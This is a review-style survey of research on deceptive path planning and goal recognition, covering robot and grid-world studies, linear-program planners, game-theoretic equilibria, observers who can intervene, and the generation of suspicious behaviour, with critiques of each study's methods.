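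The normal routes were mostly straight lines, which supports the assumption that people expect an honest traveller to take the shortest path. The deceptive routes varied much more. Three researchers checked each one for 38 features. Masters and Sardina later described these features as strategies, but many are details, such as a sharp turn or a loop. The published frequencies imply that the average deceptive route in the simplest layout had about 11 of the features. The table shows how often some of the more relevant ones appeared in each layout.

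| Feature of the drawing | Line | Line with obstacles | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move is away from the target | 80% | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| Goes straight to a decoy | 71% | 24% | 61% | 73% |
| Uses both decoys | 67% | 33% | 67% | 72% |
| Carries on past a decoy | 64% | 24% | 41% | 53% |
| Passes midway between target and decoy | 27% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Most students showed the false instead of hiding the real, and few drew paths through the midpoint, where the tipping point lies on the example map. Some categories are hard to interpret. In the triangle layout, the researchers also recorded a first move towards the target in 80% of drawings, so the two kinds of first move must overlap.

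Jian and colleagues concluded that an observer can detect deceptive intent in a route, but they didn't test this on separate observers. The three researchers agreed well about which features a drawing had, but this doesn't show that someone who knew nothing about the task could pick out the deceivers. That would probably have been easy here, because the honest routes were so direct. One student described their method as "doodling lines all over the place". But an observer can recognize that a route is deceptive without knowing where it leads, and real travellers also make detours for honest reasons.

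The instructions may have encouraged the doodling. Jian, Matsuka and colleagues (2006), in *Towards deceptive intention*, gave 33 participants a similar task in which they also had to avoid suspicious movements. Most thought that not looking suspicious mattered more than being deceitful.

### A robot that reaches for the wrong bottle

*An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) examines how a robot can hide its goal through its motion. The expanded version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), covers seven studies, including one on repeated deception.

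In the first study, six people and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In 67% of the paths, they exaggerated movement towards a decoy before turning to the real goal. In 14%, they switched between the goals, and in about 5% they kept the path ambiguous. Another 7% went straight to the decoy and then to the real goal, as in the decoy-first strategy.

The robot's model of its observer is close to the single-observation formula:

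P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) · e^(−C − V(now, g)) / e^(−V(start, g))

Here C is the cost of the path so far, which again cancels, and V is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given place. Cost in this model is squared speed added up over time, instead of distance. From this observer, Dragan and colleagues derived three kinds of motion:

- Exaggerating motion maximises the decoy's probability, added up over the whole movement.
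- Ambiguous motion minimises the gap between the probabilities of the two goals.
- Switching motion favours the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and the real goal in the second and fourth.

The planner starts with a direct path and bends it a little at a time until small changes no longer improve it. This produces smooth paths, but it can miss a better route that is very different from the direct one.

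To compare the three motions, Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 313 who answered a control question correctly. Each person watched one motion up to one of six stopping points, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Exaggerating motion misled people most, followed by ambiguous motion and then switching motion, and all differences were statistically significant. Switching motion's low ranking is unsurprising because it points to the real goal half the time.

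People were less uncertain about the ambiguous motion than the formula predicts. Many were very confident that the disc was heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle. This matters for the convoy because a tie fully protects it only from a controller who waits until she is sure.

In another study, 234 people judged a direct path and three exaggerating ones, drawn by a participant, the animator and the planner. All three exaggerating paths fooled people significantly more than the direct path did. The planner's path did almost as well as the animator's, but towards the end 65% of viewers identified its real goal. The participant's path, which circled near the decoy, fooled people for longer.

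A further 120 people judged the motion of a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Their comments suggest that they inferred the goal much as a cost-based recognizer does. Some thought the arm's first movement would be inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm later turned towards that bottle, some viewers took the turn for an adjustment of its angle or grip. A recognizer's formula doesn't allow for such explanations, so people may keep a wrong guess when a recognizer would change its ranking.

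### What people learn from being fooled

Dragan and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they tried to steal whichever bottle the robot was about to grab. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive movement. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose. Some of the other five decided the arm had to move that way because of how it was built. An observer who explains a feint this way has no reason to be more suspicious next time.

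The final study repeated the deception over six rounds, and after each guess participants saw where the disc went. Of the 60 people recruited, 51 passed the control question. One group saw only exaggerating motion and another saw only ambiguous motion. The third saw exaggerating motion mixed with honest motion, and the honest motion made the real goal obvious.

The mixture came from a simple game in which the observer gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, while the robot scores the opposite. If the robot always points to the decoy, an observer facing two goals can learn to choose the other one, so the robot's best strategy is to point to the decoy half the time, at random. Dragan and colleagues made the robot deceive in the first round, when nobody would expect it, and then follow this strategy.

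In the first round, exaggerating motion fooled everyone, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggerating motion had lost much of its effect and was significantly less deceptive than ambiguous motion. Over all six rounds, the mixture fooled people most often, and the other two didn't differ significantly from each other.

Some of the mixture's advantage may come from the particular sequence of rounds. The disc deceived in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so someone who always believed it would have been wrong in four of the six rounds. Dragan and colleagues expected the mixture and the ambiguous motion to perform about equally over a much longer series. Learning to distrust a deceiver also helps less when there are more goals, because a controller who has ruled out the convoy's apparent destination still has four others to consider.

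### An observer who considers every route

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, built a planner for situations where actions have uncertain results, such as driving in traffic. Their model of the observer uses the principle of maximum entropy. She assumes that the agent keeps its costs low but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. When actions have certain results, each route's probability then falls exponentially with its cost:

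P(route | g) ∝ e^(−cost / α)

The parameter α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects in the agent's route, from nearly optimal when α is small to wandering when it is large.

Unlike Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer, this model takes every route into account instead of just the best one. It avoids listing the routes by calculating a value for each location and goal:

V(s, g) = α log Σ e^(Q(s, a, g) / α), summed over the actions a available at s

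Q is the value of the next location minus the cost of the action, with later values discounted very slightly. The program updates these values repeatedly until they settle. The observer's prediction then depends only on the start and the current location s:

P(g | s) ∝ P(g) · e^((V(s, g) − V(start, g)) / α)

The printed version leaves out the division by α in this last step, although the earlier equations require it. If each goal had only one possible route, the result would be the single-observation formula with exponential scores and a rate of 1/α. Counting all the routes also breaks the tie on the grid with two shortest routes to one goal and 3,003 to the other. However, past detours still don't affect the observer's estimate.

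### Choosing the route with a linear program

The planner gives each action a cost that depends on the observer's prediction. For exaggeration, this cost is:

f = 1 + P(real goal) − P(leading decoy)

If the decoy has a probability of 0.9 and the real goal 0.1, a step costs 0.2. If the probabilities are the other way round, it costs 1.8. For ambiguity, the planner instead adds up the differences between the probabilities of every pair of goals. It then solves:

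minimise Σ γ^T(s) · f(s, a) · x(s, a), summed over all locations and actions

The unknown x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a at location s, and T(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s. The constraints make the agent enter and leave each intermediate location equally often and give it the best possible chance of reaching the real goal. This linear program is usually much easier to solve than a problem with whole-number unknowns, such as the one in Xu and colleagues' planner. It also doesn't reward extra loops, because extra steps never lower the total cost. A second linear program then picks the quickest of the equally deceptive solutions.

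The discount γ, a number greater than 0 and at most 1, sets how much extra path length the agent will accept for the sake of deception. With γ at 1, steps far from the start count in full, so the agent tends to avoid long detours. With γ at 0.8, a step taken ten moves from the start counts about 11% as much, so the agent is more likely to take them. However, the discount also applies to steps that reveal the real goal, so if that goal is far from the start, revealing it near the end has little effect on which path the planner chooses.

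In one of Savas and colleagues' examples, lowering γ to 0.8 changed a modest exaggeration into something like the decoy-first route. Once α reached 20, the observer expected such random behaviour that no route could mislead her much, so the agent took a shortest one.

### Two tests against earlier methods

Savas and colleagues first tested their planner's exaggerating routes on a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles and two goals. They compared these routes with a shortest path, Dragan and colleagues' exaggerating motion and Masters and Sardina's decoy-first route. They recruited 320 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each combination of method and percentage was shown to 20 people.

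The new planner produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' method. The new planner and the decoy-first route both misled people up to the halfway checkpoint and were significantly more deceptive than the other two methods. Dragan and colleagues' method revealed the real goal soon after the first quarter, probably because the obstacles kept it from changing a direct path into a very different one.

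The printed test statistics fit 240 people and three methods, but the experiment had 320 people and four methods. Either the analysis left out one method or the figures are wrong. The main result is still believable because the differences in people's guesses are large, but the exact significance levels are doubtful.

In the second test, Savas and colleagues asked 240 participants to name the most likely and second most likely of four goals. The new planner's route was significantly more deceptive than the decoy-first route on every measure. It beat Dragan and colleagues' method on only one measure, how often the real goal was missing from both of a participant's guesses.

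The new planner's win over the decoy-first route is less significant than it seems, because the decoy was apparently on a shortest path to the real goal, so the planner in effect beat an honest route. A figure caption describes the decoy-first route as identical to the shortest path. The main text describes the new planner's route that way instead, which seems to be a slip. Savas and colleagues chose the decoy nearest to the real goal, but Masters and Sardina's rule, which picks the decoy that gives the smallest radius of maximum probability, might have led to a different choice.

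### How far the results carry over

These experiments used many people but very few maps. Savas and colleagues used one grid per test, and Dragan and colleagues used a single scene for each of their main comparisons. The results therefore suggest how other people would judge the same routes, but not how well the methods would work on other maps. Results for individual checkpoints are also imprecise. If half of 20 people guess wrong, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

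Neither team mentions warning the online participants about deception or paying them more for correct answers. Only the players in the bottle game had a score to protect. The results from unwarned participants are probably most relevant to a first encounter with a deceptive agent. Comparing them with Liu and colleagues' results wouldn't isolate the effect of a warning, because the maps and routes also differed.

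The settings were also much simpler than a city. Participants saw a marked set of goals and watched the movement without interruption, whereas a controller might have only scattered sightings and an incomplete list of destinations. Savas and colleagues did plan routes through Manhattan using real traffic speeds, but they didn't show these routes to people. When the agent needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, it had to take a shortest route, but with 40 minutes it could head for the decoy first.

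They also left ambiguous routes out of their human tests because Dragan and colleagues had found exaggeration more effective. None of these experiments included Masters and Sardina's pruned route, so they don't show whether it would fool people.

### Walking past the decoy

People and the formula should disagree most about the decoy-first route, which added 74% to the distance on game maps. Masters and Sardina claim that a person would see through this route as soon as the agent walks past the decoy. This seems like common sense, but they offer no experiment or citation for it. They also suggest that a direct route to the tipping point might fool a person for longer.

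On the example map, the path still deceives the recognizer for 6 units after the agent leaves the decoy. A person who reasons as Masters and Sardina expect would have 12 units of warning, the full distance between the goals, compared with 10 if the agent had gone straight to the real goal. The detour would help the agent only if that person had already sent the assassin to the decoy.

No experiment described here tests this directly. The closest is Savas and colleagues' first study, in which the decoy-first route misled people up to the halfway checkpoint. On the example map, that checkpoint would be 1 unit past the decoy and the next would be half a unit past the tipping point, so checkpoints spaced this way would miss nearly all of the stretch where the two predictions differ. The study's grid had a different layout, and Savas and colleagues don't say whether its halfway checkpoint came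 before or after the decoy.

Dragan and colleagues' hovering path is some evidence that people can stay fooled after an agent turns away from a decoy. The path was still misleading viewers at the last checkpoint, after the disc had started towards the real goal. But the disc had circled near the decoy without passing through it, so viewers could still believe it was about to go back.

A deceiver could turn just before the decoy, so that a person can't rule the decoy out by seeing the agent reach it and move on. On the example map, turning 1 unit early shortens the journey from 22 units to about 20.4, and the recognizer is still fooled until almost exactly the same distance from the real goal. To test whether turning early affects people's guesses, researchers could show one group the route through the decoy and another the route that turns just before it, then ask both groups to guess the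 goal at several points between the decoy and the tipping point.

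## Observers who expect deception or can intervene

A controller who thinks the convoy is using a deceptive planner could get a copy of the planner and run it once for each destination. This defeats the decoy-first strategy on the example map, where the planner sends an agent bound for the left-hand goal to the right first, and an agent bound for the right-hand goal to the left. If the agent sets off to the right, she can infer from its first step that its real goal is on the left.

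The route up the centre line holds up better, because rerunning the planner tells her nothing until the agent turns at (0, 8).

### Plans that survive a rerun

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between private and secure plans. A private plan leaves several goals possible, and a secure plan also produces the same observations whichever of those goals the planner pursues.

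They illustrate the difference with a grid that has three goals and a top row hidden from the observer. One route leaves all three goals possible, and another leaves only goals 2 and 3. Suppose a planner uses the first route for goal 1 and the second for the other two. An observer who sees the first route can rerun the planner for goals 2 and 3, get the second route both times, and conclude that the agent is going to goal 1. A secure planner would have to use the first route for all three.

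*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) builds such a planner for an observer with poor sensors. In its example, informants at a port can report that someone loaded a crate, but not which crate. The port can choose between two plans of equal cost. If it loads a sensitive crate and then takes in new cargo, the observer can use what was left to work out which crate it loaded, but she can't if the port takes in the new cargo first.

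The observer keeps a list of every situation that fits the reports, and a goal remains possible if at least one of those situations achieves it. The planner hides the real goal among k goals as follows:

1. It picks k candidate goals at random, always including the real one.
2. It picks one of these at random and plans for it as if it were real, making sure that the observations fit all k goals.
3. It discards the plan but keeps the observations.
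4. It finds a plan that reaches the real goal and produces the same observations.

An observer who reruns the planner may discover which goal it planned for in step 2, but that goal has only a 1 in k chance of being the real one. An earlier 2018 version of the paper lacked this protection and assumed that the observer had no access to the planning process.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) restates the 1/k guarantee with the requirement that the goals be independent. The observer must also have no other reason to favour one of the k goals.

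Repeated trips can weaken the guarantee too. Suppose the convoy goes to the same destination every time, out of five possible ones, and the planner picks a new set of three for each trip. The real destination is in every set, but each of the others is in only half of them. After five trips, a given decoy has a 1 in 32 chance of having been in every set. Using the same set each time would prevent this.

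The table compares these plans with optimal ones for five candidate goals and a k of 3.

| Task | Optimal length | Secure length | Extra length | Optimal planning time | Secure planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9.6 | 12.3 | 28% | 1 s | 197 s |
| Deliveries by truck and aeroplane | 23.7 | 28.6 | 21% | 8 s | 206 s |
| Deliveries by truck, with drivers on foot | 11.2 | 14.3 | 28% | 1.5 s | 145 s |

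Finding observations that fit several goals takes most of the time, averaging 113 to 159 seconds without the steps that protect against reruns. The averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems because the program ran past its 20-minute limit on either this task or a related one, so the typical time is probably longer.

Secure planning drops the assumption that the observer doesn't know how the deceiver plans, but it gives much less protection to a convoy in plain view. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives the observations only after the plan ends and that they don't show where the agent finished. If the observer can see the convoy arrive, no planner can keep its destination secret to the end. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner can often hide the goal only for the first part of the plan. They also describe an earlier secure planner, from 2018, that looks for situations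 equally far from several goals, like points on the centre line, but its search can miss a secure plan that exists.

### When both sides expect deception

An observer can also choose her response knowing that the deceiver will anticipate it. Suttle and colleagues cite two game models of this kind. One is a static game by Hespanha, Ateskan and colleagues (2000). The other is the "Eater and Mover" game (2023), in which the observer can change the agent's final payoff after watching its path. In both, deceptive signals can be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Deception can therefore be worthwhile even against an observer who expects it.

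A small game on the example map shows how this can happen. The convoy is equally likely to be going to either goal. When it has travelled 5 units, the controller must send the assassin to one of them, and he catches the convoy if she chooses correctly. The convoy has three possible openings:

| First 5 units | Total distance | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the real goal | 10 | 0 |
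| Up the centre line | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Straight towards the other goal | 14.8 | 4.8 |

Suppose the deceiver would accept up to 20 extra units of travel to avoid certain capture. In equilibrium, the convoy always goes up the centre line. The controller learns nothing from watching it, so she guesses and is right half the time.

The observer still needs a policy for the other openings. If she always believed a convoy that set off to the right, the deceiver would start to feint. If she never believed it, he would go straight to his real goal. Believing the apparent direction about 62% of the time is enough to make both feinting and going straight worse for him than the centre line.

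A naive controller, who sends the assassin to whichever goal the cost-based recognizer ranks first, never catches the convoy. To escape, the convoy only has to be slightly on the decoy's side of the centre line when she decides, which also adds about 1.7 units to its route. A controller who anticipates the deception succeeds half the time.

If there is no road up the middle, the convoy must either go straight to its real goal or feint. In equilibrium, it feints half the time, as the robot does in Dragan and colleagues' bottle game, so it travels 2.4 extra units on average. The controller again succeeds half the time.

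This result depends on the two goals being equally likely. If she initially thought the left-hand goal was more likely, she would send the assassin there whenever the convoy came up the middle. A convoy bound for that goal would then gain nothing from the detour and might as well go straight there, so the centre line would no longer conceal which goal the convoy was heading for.

The game removes the assumption of a naive observer, but each side now has to work out the other's strategy. With two destinations and three openings, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. On a real map, each extra step multiplies the number of possible routes, and Suttle and colleagues say that computing equilibria for such games remains a challenge.

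### An observer who can block roads

Suttle and colleagues' own planner avoids this computation by keeping the naive observer but allowing her to interfere. She has a list of possible interventions, such as closing a bridge, and can use one of them. She chooses the one that she expects to lengthen the agent's journey most:

observer's value = max over i of Σ P(g) · J(g, i), summed over the candidate goals

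Here P(g) is the probability the observer assigns to goal g, and J(g, i) is the cost of reaching g after intervention i. The planner can minimise this value, which Suttle and colleagues liken to ambiguity. It can instead minimise the cost of reaching the real goal after the intervention she would choose, which they liken to exaggeration. They call these value-of-information measures because each values the observer's information by what she can do with it.

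Suppose the convoy's real destination and a decoy are each 10 units away, and the controller can close one of two bridges:

| Destination | Left bridge closed | Right bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 18 | 10 |
| Decoy | 10 | 14 |

Closing the left bridge adds 8 units to the journey if the convoy is going to its real destination. Closing the right bridge adds 4 if it is going to the decoy. She therefore closes the left bridge whenever she gives the real destination a probability above one third.

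By the usual definition, the convoy is deceptive when the observer thinks the two destinations are equally likely, but she still closes the bridge it needs. She makes the same choice even if she thinks the decoy is more likely, at 60% to 40%. If the figures of 8 and 4 were swapped, she could think the real destination was 60% likely and still close the wrong bridge. Neither entropy nor the gap between the probabilities measures what matters, which is whether a change in her beliefs changes what she does.

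The two new measures also differ from each other. In the example, the ambiguity measure gives its best score when the real destination has a probability of exactly one third, because the controller then expects to gain the least from her best choice. But both closures are equally good for her at that point, so she might still close the left bridge. The exaggeration measure gives its best score anywhere below one third, where she closes the right bridge and the convoy loses nothing.

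Suttle and colleagues find a route by using either measure as the penalty for each step in Savas and colleagues' linear program. The extra computation is modest. The planner calculates penalties for every combination of goal and intervention, so five destinations and ten possible roadblocks require 50 calculations instead of 5. For a conservative planner, which prepares for the worst intervention at every point, the computation doubles with each additional possible roadblock.

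Suttle and colleagues used two grids to compare their planner with this conservative one and with Savas and colleagues' two measures. On the first grid, the older measures mostly produced shortest routes. With the new planner, the agent feinted towards the right-hand roadblock, which would leave the shortest route to the real goal open. On the second grid, the observer could affect the journey to only two of the goals. Under the older measures, the agent often made detours towards the other goals, which added distance without changing what the observer would do.

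In the trials with real interventions, the agent followed its deceptive route until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route. The new planner did well during what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when the agent's position strongly affects the observer's beliefs and the observer's choice strongly affects the journey. On the first grid, this window covered steps 1 to 5, and the new planner beat the older measures and matched or beat the conservative planner during those steps. On the second grid, the window covered steps 19 to 30, but the older ambiguity measure did better than the new planner after step 26.

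Outside these windows, the results were mixed, and the older measures did better on the first grid. Suttle and colleagues describe the windows only in general terms, so a deceiver has no formula for finding them on a new map. They also measure each intervention's harm from the start of the journey, so the planner treats closing a bridge as harmful even if the convoy has already crossed it. This may explain some of the weaker results.

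The planner allows for an observer who can intervene as well as watch. The deceiver can still lead her to waste her intervention, but he has to know which interventions she can make. The planner is still designed for an observer who doesn't suspect that his movements are deceptive, so one who expected a feint towards one bridge could close the other.

An observer can also deceive the agent by interfering without being noticed. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* describes a thief looking for a diamond in a showroom with automatic doors. He thinks the doors open at random, but a hidden defender chooses which ones open and tries to lead him into a trap. If he waits in a room with three doors and the same one keeps opening, he may become suspicious, because a particular door would open four times in a row by chance only once in 81 tries. The defender's planner therefore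 limits how many steps it can control, and it tracks the thief's position, his chosen action and the number of controlled steps left.

### Beliefs that last too long

A human observer may also draw the wrong conclusion from what she has seen. Masters and colleagues introduced extended goal recognition in 2021 to predict what she will believe. It drops the assumption that observers handle evidence without mistakes, but its purpose is to give a deceiver a better model of a person.

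One change is to use the probabilities after each sighting as the priors for the next. This counts earlier movements more than once, but Masters and colleagues argue that people do something similar. They cite an experiment in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon, and kept believing in it despite later evidence against it. They also reran Ramírez and Geffner's "Noisy Walk", in which the agent goes to goal E. With updated priors, goal D was still more probable than E even after the agent reached E.

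On the example map, updating the priors lets an agent keep deceiving the observer inside the radius of maximum probability. Suppose the agent walks halfway to the decoy and then straight to its real goal, and the observer sees it after every unit of travel. With fixed priors, the recognizer starts ranking the real goal first when the agent is 6.6 units from it. With updated priors, it still ranks the decoy first at 2.8 units, inside the radius of 6. If the agent goes all the way to the decoy first, the decoy still ranks first when the agent reaches the real goal. The observer would have to see the agent there four more times before ranking the real goal first.

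This contradicts Masters and Sardina's expectation that the decoy-first route would stop fooling people once the agent reached the decoy. Either could be right, depending on what a person sees. Someone watching from a distance may notice only that the agent has spent most of its journey on the decoy's side of the map.

The framework also includes three features of human attention and memory:

- **Confirmation bias:** the observer's confidence depends on how well the latest sighting fits what she expected.
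- **Selective attention:** at each moment, she remembers only one of the things she could have noticed. The deceiver can pay to make an event more or less noticeable. For example, a convoy could use its sirens on the way to the decoy and turn them off when it leaves.
- **Memory decay:** older observations fade, and irrelevant ones are more likely to be forgotten. The first observation she still remembers replaces the agent's real starting point.

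Forgetting can also work against the deceiver. Suppose the agent has walked halfway to the decoy, to (3, 4), and the observer has forgotten everything before that. If she compares path costs from (3, 4) with equal priors, the real goal ranks first as soon as the agent turns towards it, because her comparison leaves out the earlier steps towards the decoy.

Updating the priors takes only one extra multiplication per goal at each sighting. Modelling memory takes more work, since the recognizer needs new optimal costs whenever the remembered starting point changes. The deceiver also has to estimate what a particular observer will notice and forget, which can't be calculated from a map.

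### Judging suspicion separately

None of these models gives the observer a way to conclude that something is wrong before she knows where the agent is going. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, define suspicion as uncertainty about an agent's motives combined with a sense of risk. They mark some candidate goals as risky and describe three kinds of behaviour that might make an observer suspicious:

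- **Obfuscation:** a risky goal is about as likely as some other goal.
- **Loitering:** the agent pauses or returns to the same places at about the radius of maximum probability of a risky goal.
- **Deception:** some other goal is at least as likely as the real, risky one.

Two agents can therefore leave the observer equally unsure of where they are going, while one looks more suspicious than the other. For example, someone pacing outside a bank vault is more worrying than someone pacing outside a café. The self-adjusting recognizer would lower its confidence in both cases because it responds to wasted movement wherever it happens.

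Masters and colleagues propose a "shoe-tying" algorithm for deception, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone. The agent goes halfway to its real goal, makes a purposeful trip to a random place, and repeats this until it is inside the radius. The method needs no goal recognizer, but it doesn't always meet their definition of deception. On the example map, the first half of the direct route is truthful at every step and ends 5 units from the real goal, already inside the radius. The detours can hide the goal only if the observer thinks the random places might also be destinations.

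In the experiment, 30 people watched videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and aeroplanes delivering chemicals. They were warned in the instructions that some agents might be trying to steal boxes, damage equipment or cause an explosion. They could press "Safe" to end the video, or "Suspicious", which then let them press "Stop".

| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Steps before pressing it | Distance from nearest risky goal | Actions between "Suspicious" and "Stop" |
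|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct route to a risky goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

The abstract describes the three behaviours as significantly more suspicious than the baselines, but participants flagged the direct route to a risky goal most often. This is probably because anyone who wanted to stop an obviously dangerous agent had to press "Suspicious" first. The first column therefore counts participants who were sure the agent was dangerous as well as those who only suspected it.

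The time between the two buttons is a better measure of suspicion, and it was longest for loitering. But a loitering agent also gives people more time to hesitate, because it stays near the risky goal without reaching it. Participants let deceptive and obfuscating agents get about three steps closer to a risky goal than direct ones before flagging them. Deception rarely stopped participants from flagging an agent, but it did delay them, even though they knew that some agents might be hostile.

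An observer who already has the optimal costs needs little extra computation to calculate the radius for each risky goal and check whether the agent repeats itself nearby. Masters and colleagues used the definitions only to generate suspicious behaviour and left recognizing it to future work, so their study doesn't show how often such a check would flag honest people.

False alarms would be hard to avoid when the decoy lies directly behind the real goal, because a test based on movement cannot distinguish the deceiver from an honest traveller bound for the decoy until one of them stops. A deceiver with two agents could also exploit the observer's suspicion. Masters and colleagues suggest that one agent could loiter to hold the observer's attention while the other goes to the real goal.
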